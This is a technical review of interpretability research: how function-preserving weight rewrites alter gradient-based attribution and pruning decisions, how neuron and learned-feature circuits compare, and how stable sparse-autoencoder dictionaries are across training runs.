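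## Can rewriting the weights change the scores while the function stays the same?

Many different sets of weights can compute the same function, just as the same activations can be described in many bases. A function-preserving rewrite changes the weights but leaves the output the same on every input. Any score that depends on the stored weights may therefore differ between two copies of a model that behave identically.

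The network $f(x) = bax$ with weights $a = 2$ and $b = 3$ computes $6x$, and it still does if we halve $a$ and double $b$. At $x = 1$, this change raises the gradient with respect to $a$ from 3 to 6 and lowers the gradient with respect to $b$ from 2 to 1. Setting $a = 6$ and $b = 1$ also gives $6x$, but now the gradient is 1 with respect to $a$ and 6 with respect to $b$. In all three versions, each weight multiplied by its gradient is 6.

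The same problem arose earlier with sharpness, a measure of how steeply the loss rises around the trained weights. Some researchers had linked sharpness to how well a network generalises, but *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) cites Dinh and colleagues' 2017 result that rescaling the weights can change sharpness without changing the function.

### Rewrites inside heads and MLPs

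An attention head's scores depend on its query and key weights only through the product $W_Q W_K^{\top}$. Multiplying the query weights by $c$ and the key weights by $1/c$ therefore changes nothing. The same goes for any invertible matrix $A$ of the head's size:

$$W_Q \to W_Q A, \qquad W_K \to W_K A^{-\top}, \qquad W_Q A\,(W_K A^{-\top})^{\top} = W_Q W_K^{\top}.$$

The value and output weights can be rewritten in the same way. The head only takes weighted sums of value vectors before multiplying by $W_O$, so $W_V B$ and $B^{-1}W_O$ give the same result as $W_V$ and $W_O$.

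For a head with 64 dimensions, $A$ and $B$ each have 4,096 free entries. Wang and Wang proved in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures* that the only other rewrite of standard attention is reordering the heads. They counted over 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a model with 110 million parameters.

MLPs allow much less. The gated MLP in Llama-style models computes

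$$\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(xW_g)\odot xW_u\big)\,W_d,$$

where SiLU is a smooth nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. For each neuron, we can multiply its column of the "up" weights $W_u$ by $c$ and its row of the "down" weights $W_d$ by $1/c$. The gate weights $W_g$ must stay as they are, because SiLU doesn't scale in proportion to its input. Mixing neurons fails for a similar reason. As *GaugeQuant* (2026) explains, one can insert a rotation and its inverse just before $W_d$, but the weights can't fully absorb the rotation. So these rewrites can rescale or reorder neurons without blending them, whereas they can blend the coordinates inside a head.

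### What position embeddings and normalisation rule out

Rotary position embeddings remove most of the freedom in the query and key weights. They split each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotate each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Since these rotations come between $W_Q$ and $W_K$, the matrix $A$ cancels only if it commutes with them. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) shows that this leaves exactly one rotation and one scaling factor for each pair. For a 64-dimensional head, that reduces the number of free parameters from 4,096 to 64, while the freedom in the value and output weights is unchanged.

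Many models also use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head and one value head, so the same rewrite must apply to the whole group. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) calculates the combined effect. In a layer with 32 query heads, 4 key heads and 64 dimensions per head, a rewrite of the query and key weights that preserves the function has 256 free parameters instead of 131,072.

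That is still enough to change what an analyst measures inside a head. Suppose two keys, before the positional rotation, are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1, 0). Their cosine similarity is 0. If we triple the first pair of coordinates in every key and divide the same pair in every query by 3, all attention scores stay the same, but the cosine becomes 0.8. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that this can affect KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. KeyDiff can discard different tokens in two copies of a model that differ only by such a rewrite. These rewrites don't affect the residual stream, so cosines measured there don't have this particular problem.

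In the residual stream, normalisation rules out stretching a single axis but not rotating the whole stream. Learned gains, small constants in the normalisation denominator and the residual additions complicate even the rewrites that look permissible.

However, normalisation also makes one rewrite possible, because it discards the overall scale of the stream. Write a layer as $h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(\mathrm{norm}(h_{\ell-1}))$, and choose a positive number $a_\ell$ for every layer. The rescaled stream $\tilde h_\ell = a_\ell h_\ell$ then satisfies

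$$\tilde h_\ell = \frac{a_\ell}{a_{\ell-1}}\,\tilde h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell F_\ell\big(\mathrm{norm}(\tilde h_{\ell-1})\big),$$

and the final normalisation removes the last factor before the model computes its logits. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, used this argument to rule out measurements based on the raw size of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the final stream with respect to an earlier layer. He doubled the stream of Qwen3.5-9B from layer 20 onwards. No logit moved by more than 0.000014, but the average diagonal entry of the Jacobian at layer 19 doubled.

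An ordinary transformer has no adjustable factor on the path that carries the stream forward, so, as Mazaheri acknowledges, the rescaled network computes the same function with a slightly different architecture. The argument still undermines comparisons of raw gradient size between layers. It doesn't affect attribution patching scores, because the rescaling cancels out of them.

### An audit of gradient scores

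Engineers often treat the size of a weight gradient as a sign of importance, for instance when deciding which attention heads to prune, meaning remove to make the model smaller. Bum Jun Kim's *Same Function, Different Gradients* tests whether such decisions survive a rewrite. The audit has five steps:

1. Apply an exact function-preserving rewrite to a copy of the model.
2. Run both copies on the same examples, and reject the comparison if the logits or predictions differ by more than rounding error.
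3. Compute the gradient scores in both copies and compare the rankings.
4. Make the decision in both copies, such as pruning the lowest-scoring heads, and compare the results.
5. Repeat the comparison with a score designed to withstand the rewrite.

Kim also proved that rescaling can produce any ranking of components by raw gradient size. Let $p$ and $q$ be the squared gradient norms of a head's two paired weight matrices. After a rescaling by $c$, the head's combined score $S$ satisfies

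$$S(c)^2 = pc^2 + \frac{q}{c^2}.$$

$S^2$ has a minimum of $2\sqrt{pq}$ and no maximum. To produce a chosen ranking, we pick target scores in that order, all above every head's minimum, and solve for each head's $c$. For example, a head with $p = q = 1$ scores about 1.4, and a head with $p = q = 100$ scores about 14.1. Setting $c = 20$ for the first head raises its score to about 20, which ranks it first.

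The proof requires nonzero gradients and components that we can rescale independently. Attention heads and neurons in gated MLPs qualify, but in grouped-query attention only whole groups of heads do. Kim applied the construction to one layer of DistilBERT, a small text classifier, and reversed the ranking of all 12 heads without changing any predictions, using scaling factors from 0.16 to 4.5.

The experiments covered DistilBERT, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on language-understanding tasks. They also covered a vision transformer, GPT-2-medium, GPT-2-large, the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, and six low-rank adapters, which are small trainable additions to a model's weights. None of these models is large by current standards, but the rewrites are algebraically exact and work at any size.

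In 66 audits of single layers in the text classifiers, the median overlap between the two copies' top three heads by gradient size was 1/3, so a typical rewrite replaced two of the three. These rewrites used factors from 0.125 to 10. The effect also appeared in the MLPs of three TinyLlama layers, where the two copies' top 128 neurons, out of 5,632, had a median overlap of 0.352.

The most striking result came from an ELECTRA model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews with 95.18% accuracy. In each copy, Kim pruned the 22 of 144 heads with the smallest gradients. Accuracy fell to 50.92%, about as good as guessing, with the original weights, but only to 94.84% with the rewritten ones. The two lists of pruned heads had 18 in common. By luck, the rewrite gave a better list, which spared two heads in the final layer, while the list from the original weights included every head in that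 layer.

This was the largest gap in 14 such audits, so it doesn't show how severe the problem usually is. With RoBERTa on the same task, the copies also disagreed about which heads to prune, but the accuracy gap stayed below one percentage point for every rewrite of the value and output weights that Kim tried. The gap may have stayed small because several heads do similar work, so removing one rather than another makes little difference.

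### How unbalanced are real models?

Kim's theorem allows any rescaling, but ordinary training doesn't seem to produce extreme ones. Kim compared the norms of paired weights in eight public text and vision models. The largest ratio was 1.19 for query and key weights and 1.43 for value and output weights. Rescaling by factors between 0.837 and 1.077 would have equalized the norms in every pair. Fine-tuning DistilBERT for three epochs barely changed the ratios.

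Even the mildest rewrites in the audit, with factors from 0.5 to 2, go well beyond this, since a factor of 2 changes the ratio of the paired norms fourfold. They produced an accuracy gap of 17.89 percentage points after pruning RoBERTa on a paraphrase task. Kim concludes that imbalances of the size found in ordinary models can change such decisions, but the experiments don't quite establish this because they used larger factors.

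Larger changes can happen when engineers prepare a model for use. Quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits, works better when the weights have similar ranges, so engineers often rescale adjacent layers first. *GaugeQuant* learns rotations of the value and output weights for the same purpose. Slicing methods rotate the residual stream before deleting rows and columns from the weight matrices. *GaugeRoPE* (2026), which compresses stored keys, folds rotations of the rotary pairs into the query and key weights before the model runs. Ranking heads by gradient size after one of these rescalings or rotations may give a different list than ranking them in the original download, even before any lossy compression.

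One could reply that training produces one particular set of weights, and that the gradients are facts about that set. Yao and colleagues accept this reply for measurements of representations, but they argue that a researcher who wants to make a broader claim must show that the measurement is stable across random seeds and training runs. The same standard seems fair for gradient rankings.

### Which attribution scores survive?

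Attributions to the input are safe because the function alone determines the gradient with respect to its input. As a check, Kim compared pixel gradients in the original and rewritten vision transformers, and their cosine similarity was at least 0.99998 on every image. (Whether every attribution method should have this property is a question about axioms, taken up later.)

Inside the network, multiplying a gradient by the corresponding weight or activation cancels the effect of simple rescaling, as in the two-weight example. Many pruning methods use such products instead of raw gradients, so simple rescaling doesn't change their scores. The same is true of attribution patching.

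However, attribution patching scores for individual value coordinates can still change if someone rotates a head's value weights and undoes the rotation in the output weights. This mixes the coordinates just as a change of basis does, but the change is in the model file's weights, so the same code can give different scores even though the analyst hasn't chosen a new basis.

Whether a rewrite changes a score depends on the part being scored. A score for a whole head's output stays the same because the output itself does. Scores for individual MLP neurons also stay the same if they are activation changes multiplied by gradients, since the available rewrites can't mix neurons. Scores for individual value coordinates can change because rewrites can mix them. With rotary embeddings, a query or key coordinate can mix only with its partner, so the combined score of each pair stays the same.

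Rewrites also limit what we can say about the weights themselves. Sidharth SS (2026), in *Your Query Is My Key*, derived an identity for attention without position embeddings:

$$W_Q^{\top}G_Q = G_K^{\top}W_K,$$

where $G_Q$ and $G_K$ are the gradients with respect to the query and key weights. Taking the trace of both sides shows that the weight-times-gradient products have the same sum over a head's query weights as over its key weights. That sum therefore can't tell us whether the queries or the keys matter more. The equality of the sums also holds with rotary embeddings, because it follows from simple rescaling, which they allow.

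### Remedies

The remedy that takes the least work is to balance each pair of weights before computing gradients. For factors $B$ and $A$, this means multiplying $B$ by $c = \sqrt{\lVert A\rVert/\lVert B\rVert}$ and dividing $A$ by $c$, which makes their norms equal. Every rescaled copy ends up with the same balanced pair and therefore the same gradients. In all 66 audits, balancing restored complete agreement on the top three heads. However, copies can agree on a bad choice of heads, so their agreement doesn't show whether the choice is good. When Kim repeatedly removed the highest-scoring heads from RoBERTa on the paraphrase task, both balanced copies fell to 68.63% accuracy, while one unbalanced copy kept 82.11%. The aim was to remove important heads, so the larger fall may mean that the balanced ranking was better.

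Function-space ablation removes a head's output and measures how much the logits change, without using gradients. Since a rewrite leaves that output unchanged, removing it has the same effect in every copy, even if the rewrite mixes the coordinates inside the head. This score also agreed in all 66 audits. Like activation patching, ablation requires a separate run of the model for each head.

Kim's third remedy measures the gradient with respect to the product $M = BA$, which no rewrite of the factors can change. Let $Z$ be that gradient. Let $\Pi_B$ be the projection onto the space spanned by the columns of $B$, and $\Pi_A$ the projection onto the space spanned by the rows of $A$. The score is

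$$\big\lVert \Pi_B Z + Z\Pi_A - \Pi_B Z\Pi_A \big\rVert_F.$$

This is the size of the part of $Z$ that small changes to the factors can act on. The subtraction removes the overlap between the first two terms. Replacing $B$ and $A$ with $BG$ and $G^{-1}A$, for any invertible $G$, leaves $M$ and both spaces unchanged, so the score doesn't change. In the two-weight example, the score in every copy is 1, which is the derivative of $f$ with respect to $ba$. We can compute the score from the ordinary gradients of the two factors, without forming $Z$. It applies wherever the loss depends on the factors only through their product, so it doesn't apply to query and key weights under rotary embeddings.

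*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to comparing models. For a class of networks that can be written as tensors, it builds a similarity measure that ignores differences due to rewrites.

The product score gives one number for the whole pair and does not score its individual coordinates. Ablation can't give them a fixed score either, because deleting "coordinate 5" of a value vector removes something different in each copy. Kim proved that, across all rewrites of a pair with at least two coordinates, deleting one coordinate can change the product $M$ by any amount from the smallest nonzero singular value of $M$ upwards. A claim about a single value coordinate therefore needs a reason to prefer that coordinate system, and the attention architecture doesn't provide one.

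## How different is the circuit when neurons are replaced by learned features?

Unlike value coordinates, MLP neurons form a privileged basis, but much recent circuit research has replaced them with learned features. How much this changes the circuit depends on which neurons we compare the features with and how we score them.

### Two sets of coordinates in one MLP

Arora and colleagues compared neurons and features on a benchmark from *Sparse Feature Circuits*, a 2025 paper by Marks, Rager and colleagues. Marks and colleagues built circuits from sparse-autoencoder features instead of whole attention heads and MLPs, and included the autoencoders' errors as separate components of the circuit.

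The benchmark tests subject-verb agreement with four sentence templates. In the simplest, "The parents" should lead to "are" instead of "is". In a harder one, "The athlete that the managers like" should lead to "does", even though the plural "managers" is closer to the verb. Each sentence has a counterfactual partner in which the relevant noun is switched from singular to plural or the reverse.

For each template, Arora and colleagues scored the parts of Llama 3.1 8B on 300 pairs of sentences. They built circuits of different sizes from the highest-scoring parts and tested them on 40 other pairs, replacing ablated activations with their averages. The features came from Llama Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders with eight times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions.

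The first experiment used integrated gradients with ten steps. Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP output coordinates, at similar faithfulness and completeness, even though each MLP in this model has 14,336 neurons and only 4,096 output coordinates. A single active neuron usually changes nearly all the output coordinates, so a ranking of output coordinates spreads that neuron's effect over thousands of entries.

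According to Arora and colleagues, earlier work compared learned features with MLP outputs, which it treated as the "neurons". Part of the features' apparent advantage therefore came from comparing them with coordinates that the architecture doesn't favour. The pattern was similar in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. In the smaller model, a dictionary four times as large made little difference to the size of the feature circuits.

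### What RelP changes

Neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than feature circuits under integrated gradients. Switching to RelP closed this gap, and about 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules of the method, which Arora's group developed at the same time. Each rule corrects a case where multiplying an activation by its ordinary gradient gives a misleading result.

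Normalisation layers divide a vector by its size, so doubling the input barely changes the output. As a result, the products of activations and gradients sum to almost zero, however large the output is. RelP holds the denominator constant, which makes the operation linear.

The SiLU function, $x\,\sigma(x)$, has a different problem. Its gradient is zero at its minimum, near $x = -1.28$, even though its output there is −0.28. RelP holds $\sigma(x)$ at its current value of 0.22, so multiplying by the input, −1.28, gives the full −0.28. RelP also holds attention patterns constant, as attribution graphs do.

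Gated MLPs multiply two activations, which causes attribution scores to count the output twice. If a neuron multiplies 2 by 3 to get 6, the gradient with respect to each factor is the other factor. Multiplying each factor by its gradient gives a score of 6, so the total is 12. The "half rule" halves both gradients, which reduces each score to 3.

These rules make the scores add up, but they also remove real effects, such as a part's influence on attention patterns. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared scores from attribution patching and RelP with the results of activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts about one person giving something to another. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The researchers summed the scores over all the coordinates of each vector before comparing them, so this result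 supports RelP for whole vectors but doesn't test its scores for single neurons.

Arora and colleagues' results let us separate the effect of the basis from that of the attribution method. Moving from output coordinates to neurons shrank the circuits a hundredfold when both were scored with integrated gradients. Switching from integrated gradients to RelP for neurons closed the remaining gap with features. RelP improved circuits of MLP autoencoder features only slightly, and those of residual-stream features not at all. Researchers using the same model, dictionaries and prompts would therefore conclude that features give smaller circuits than neurons if they used integrated gradients, but that the two give circuits of about the same size if they used RelP.

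The attribution method matters less for large components. Arora and colleagues measured how far faithfulness was from 1, averaged over circuit sizes, on a benchmark of five tasks that scores connections between whole heads and MLPs. The average distance was 0.08 for both RelP and plain edge attribution patching, and 0.10 for a version with integrated gradients.

A small set of neurons can still have many connections. When Arora and colleagues scored the edges among the top 1,000 neurons, RelP passed 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges. RelP worked best when edge weights included only the direct effect of one neuron on another, not effects routed through other MLPs.

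They also traced how an instruction-tuned version of the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The circuit had 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital", that Anthropic researchers had found with transcoder features in a different model. Rescaling the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. They picked the neurons by hand and already knew the published groups, so the match is weaker evidence than it might seem. Stronger evidence is that rescaling the activation of one "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions.

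### What features add, and what they cost

The usual argument for features is that neurons have too many meanings. Ameisen and colleagues also found that both kinds of transcoder reconstructed the MLP outputs much better than neurons did when few units were active, and that their features were easier to interpret. But for this comparison they set every neuron below a threshold to zero. Arora and colleagues object that this leaves out the obvious alternative of keeping all the neurons and applying the same gradient-based tracing to them.

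In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) repeated the comparison with thresholded neurons on Gemma 3 4B. Keeping only the most active neurons again reconstructed the MLP output and matched the model's predictions less well than transcoders did. They then trained a single linear map to correct the output of the remaining neurons. With this correction, the neurons matched the predictions better than transcoders did, although their reconstruction error was still much higher. They conclude that some of what transcoders learn doesn't matter for the model's behaviour. That seems plausible, but part of the neurons' advantage may come from the linear map's training, which also rewarded matching the predictions, unlike ordinary transcoder training.

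In the same study, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their highest activations, but clearly harder over the full range of activations. Neurons also missed very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for detectors of 1,500 two-word phrases and checked whether the text that activated each detector most strongly contained the phrase. It did for 75.6% of the phrases when the detectors were transcoder features, and for almost none when they were neurons.

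But features can be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger dictionaries made such features even narrower, a problem called feature splitting. In a related problem, absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general one, so the general feature represents something like "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". In both cases, a circuit may contain several features where a person would expect one, and the number depends on the size of the dictionary.

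Features also bring reconstruction errors, which neurons don't have. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request garbled with odd spelling and capitalization. Almost all the graph's nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what had led to the refusal.

Both kinds of graph usually have too many nodes to read one by one, so researchers merge similar nodes. Ameisen and colleagues did this by hand. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated it for neurons. It records which input tokens drive each neuron and which output logits the neuron affects, then groups neurons with similar records. The analyst still has to choose the number of groups, and the resulting summary of the graph depends on that choice.

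### Many transcoder features are nearly neurons

Two circuits could be equally small and faithful but have no parts in common. Shabalin and Piotrowski checked whether transcoder features match individual neurons. A gated neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so they treated each neuron as two parts, each with one input direction and one output direction. They called a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder both had a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with the input and output directions, respectively, of the same neuron.

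In 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron features were a minority of the dictionary but were active more than ten times as often as other features on average. In the late layers of the Gemma models, they accounted for 57.9% of all feature activations at 1 billion parameters and 82.8% at 27 billion. The share depends on how the transcoder was trained, and it was between 13% and 25% in a separate series of transcoders for one layer of Gemma 3 4B.

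In the last third of the layers, neuron features made up at least 40% of the nodes in attribution graphs for every transcoder but one, which had about 38%. In early layers the share was at most 33%, and it fell further with heavier pruning. Replacing neurons with features therefore seems to change the early part of a circuit much more than the late part.

In the layer examined, even a feature that closely matched a neuron in direction typically fired about a third as often as that neuron, on a subset of the same contexts. Features that match no neuron vary more from one training run to another.

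The circuit also depends on the type of dictionary. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) used both transcoders and sparse autoencoders to trace a question about the winner of a German basketball league in Gemma 2 2B. The two circuits overlapped in the higher layers, but the autoencoder circuit had no nodes in some layers, such as 4 to 7, where the transcoders had features for dates and times. The comparison used only one question, so the difference might not be typical.

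*Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests whether a transcoder or an autoencoder is closer to the network's own computation. It uses a model built so that each MLP output is a sum of a few known vectors. The average cosine similarity with the true vectors was 52.6% higher for the transcoder's directions than for the autoencoder's. The transcoder did better because it learned from the MLP's input as well as its output. The result is encouraging for transcoders, but an ordinary MLP may not have such a sparse structure to recover.

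### Per-layer and cross-layer graphs

The choice between per-layer and cross-layer transcoders changes the shape of an attribution graph. On the capital-country analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that the average path from input to output was 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a cross-layer one. The per-layer graph contained a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen features. In the cross-layer graph, features in layer 1 replaced the whole chain.

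Shorter paths also help explain why fewer traces end at error nodes in cross-layer graphs. On the earlier sample prompt, features supplied about the same share of the important nodes' direct inputs in both graphs, 0.80 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.78 with the per-layer ones. But losses compound with each step, so if each step keeps 80% of the influence, two steps keep 64% and four keep 41%.

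The model may not take the short path, though. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph also showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening one another over several layers. The cross-layer graph couldn't show this, because each of its features writes directly to all later layers. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter graph misdescribes the original model if the model does work this way.

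Output tests may not distinguish between the two kinds of replacement. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that they performed very similarly when they replaced MLPs in an image model. Both worked well in late layers and badly when they replaced every layer for every part of the image. Two replacements can thus give similar outputs while assigning the intermediate steps to different layers.

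### Which weights between features do useful work?

To find rules that hold on every prompt, a researcher could look at the virtual weights between features without their activations. But because feature directions overlap, unrelated features can still have a large weight between them. A weight that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour is called an interference weight.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured how common interference weights are. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and no normalisation, and replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features. They then wrote out all of the roughly 331 million weights that connect tokens, positions, features and logits.

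They measured two properties of these weights. The first, effectiveness, estimates how much a weight changes the model's predicted probabilities:

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big].$$

Here $a$ lists the weight's contributions to the logits, $p$ is the model's probability for each token, and the average runs over the training text. If a weight adds 1 to the logit of a single token with probability 0.5, its effectiveness is 0.125. If the token's probability is 0.001, the effectiveness is about 0.0005, because the token remains very unlikely. The other property, helpfulness, is how much the model's loss rises when the weight is removed, so it is negative for a harmful weight.

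For example, the model correctly predicts a final "E" after "ACETYLCHOLIN", whose last token is "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any output token favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", and it slightly raises the loss. Sorting the weights by effectiveness instead of size moves "E" to second place. Size isn't always misleading, since the largest weights from a feature for Chinese text did favour tokens that occur in Chinese.

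Large weights can also cancel each other out. One feature detects line breaks in code, but its largest positive inputs came from token positions. These inputs arrived both directly and through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancelled, leaving a roughly constant total. A researcher who read only the direct weights would have thought the feature tracked position.

Across the whole model, the most effective weights were nearly all helpful. In each family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But this still leaves about 50 million weights, while the original model had 2.9 million parameters. In a random sample, 47.6% of the weights were helpful on average, many only slightly. Turner and colleagues estimate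 that the top 2.43% would keep 90% of the total helpfulness, ignoring interactions between removed weights.

A better basis would probably do more to make the model readable than a better way of ranking weights. Attribution graphs avoid much of the interference because they include only the features active on a given prompt. Claims about how one feature affects another on all prompts lack this restriction, so they need to be checked on real data.

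### How much do two circuits overlap?

The overlap measures used to compare circuits can mislead even when both circuits use the same kind of parts. Sheng and Fu (2026) studied this in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, using transformers trained to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Some tasks require one rule, such as proving "$p$ and $q$" from proofs of $p$ and $q$. Others combine rules, such as proving "($p$ and $q$) or $r$".

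Sheng and Fu compared an ordinary model with one in which training had forced 75% of the weights to zero. They extracted three kinds of graph from each model: a compact circuit of MLP neurons and attention outputs, a wider graph that includes the surrounding connections, and a graph pruned to stay within a limit on the loss. For each pair of graphs, they took the ten highest-scoring items from each and divided the number of shared items by the number of distinct items across both lists. Two lists that share eight items score 8/12, or about 0.67.

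Groups of similar edges had an overlap of 0.163, barely above the random baseline of 0.155. Attention heads had an overlap of 0.666, largely because of how the code broke ties. Many heads had equal scores, and the code chose among them in the order it listed them, so it tended to pick the same ones in both models. With random tie-breaking, the overlap fell to 0.028. The higher figure is therefore weak evidence that the models used the same heads but connected them differently. The abstract posted in July 2026 described the selected heads as stable, but the revised paper no longer supports that conclusion.

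Counting the query and key sides of a head as two parts instead of one barely changed the size of the two larger kinds of graph. The average share of available parts they contained differed by at most 0.024, and the ranking of the training conditions by graph size stayed the same. But graphs of the same size can contain different parts, so the two ways of counting may still lead to different connections.

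Even a high overlap may be little better than chance. When Sheng and Fu extracted graphs twice from the same model, the edge groups overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80. For the sparse model, random lists of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77, because there were few groups to choose from.

Circuits can overlap little between models without being arbitrary. In the sparse model, Sheng and Fu removed the parts that appeared in the circuit for a combined task but not in the circuits for its individual rules. Accuracy on the combined tasks fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single-rule tasks stayed at 99.5% or higher.

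## Do two dictionaries trained on the same model give the same graph?

A circuit can change even if the analyst uses only one type of dictionary. Training starts from random weights, so two sparse autoencoders with the same design and training data can end up with different features. A graph built from one may have nodes and edges that a graph built from the other lacks.

### How many features recur across training runs?

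Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on one MLP of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 features and saw the same data in the same order, and only the random seed for the starting weights differed. Because the order of features is arbitrary, Paulo and Belrose paired them one to one to maximize total cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features met this standard, and 30% did in dictionaries with 131,072 features for Llama 3 8B.

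Features without a good match in another dictionary were often meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and a short description of it predicted its activity well. Training more dictionaries increased the share of features with a match only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's features still had no match in any of the other eight.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) got a more favourable result from 96 TopK autoencoders trained on the residual stream of GPT-2. A TopK autoencoder keeps the $k$ largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

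The two studies used different activations and training data, but two other differences probably also affected their results. Gerasimov and colleagues used dictionaries half the size, and Paulo and Belrose had found that smaller dictionaries overlap more. Gerasimov and colleagues also compared only decoder directions, which is a looser test. For graphs, the test is incomplete because an edge weight depends on both the source's decoder direction and the target's encoder direction.

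Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable features damaged next-token predictions much less than removing stable ones. Unstable features were active less often, so the researchers removed four times as many of them to make the comparison fair. Many of the unstable features responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

The share of unstable features also depends on the type of autoencoder. With ReLU and a penalty on the size of the coefficients, 0.3% of the features were unstable, but the reconstruction explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the main TopK version. Longer training reduced the unstable share of the TopK features until it levelled off at about 8%.

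### Subspaces that recur when features don't

Gerasimov and colleagues found that subspaces fitted to the directions of one run's unstable features also fit the unstable features of other runs well. This could happen if many concepts share a few dimensions, because many different sets of directions would then describe them about equally well, and the random seed would determine which set the autoencoder learns.

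To test this explanation, the researchers generated artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features. They drew 80 of these freely and placed the other 20 in one plane. Dictionaries trained from different seeds almost always recovered the first 80. Features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, although the dictionaries recovered the plane itself fairly consistently.

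Crowding can cause this kind of instability, though it may not be the only cause in language models. The recurring subspace in GPT-2 is large, and its effective number of dimensions was about 60% of the residual stream's, compared with 80% for the stable features. We therefore learn little about a feature from knowing that it lies in this subspace.

### When agreement comes from a shared starting point

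The archetypal autoencoder, a proposed remedy for instability, requires every dictionary direction to be a weighted average of typical activations. Its inventors reported in 2025 that it gave much more stable dictionaries. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found that the runs compared in that work had all started from the same typical activations, so the dictionaries were identical before training began.

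Brzozowski and Chung repeated the experiment on Pythia-160M with different random starting points. After 50 million tokens, the average cosine distance between two archetypal dictionaries was about 0.35, compared with about 0.17 for ordinary TopK dictionaries. Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability (agreement at the end of training) from stabilisation (convergence from different starting points), and only stabilisation is evidence that the data determine the features.

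Brzozowski and Chung also found that a shared mean can inflate cosine similarity. Activations often have a large mean component in common, so directions close to this mean look similar whatever else they represent. The typical activations used to initialize the archetypal dictionaries had an average cosine similarity of 0.36 with one another, which fell to 0.002 after they subtracted the mean.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that all the autoencoders in Gemma Scope, its public collection, started from the same seed. The shared seed may make those dictionaries more alike, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

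Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how sharing starting weights affects agreement between dictionaries for Pythia-70M. For dictionaries with different starting weights, the share of features with a close match rose during training to about 20%. For two dictionaries with the same starting weights but trained on the data in a different order, the share fell during training to 30%, which was still higher than for the dictionaries with different starting weights.

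Brzozowski and Chung's *Aligned Training* (2026) forces the inner product of each feature's encoder and decoder directions to equal 1, which removes some of the freedom that lets training runs diverge. In Gemma 2 2B, this made dictionaries from different seeds more similar throughout training, though still not identical.

### Do larger dictionaries find the true features?

The choice of dictionary size raises a similar problem. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any size gives canonical units, meaning a unique and complete list of features that cannot be broken down further.

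Adding single features from a larger GPT-2 dictionary to a smaller one tests whether the smaller one leaves things out. If the reconstruction improves, the feature has added something new, and if it gets worse, the feature duplicates what was already there. In a dictionary of 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768. Features like these, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure", tended to improve the reconstruction.

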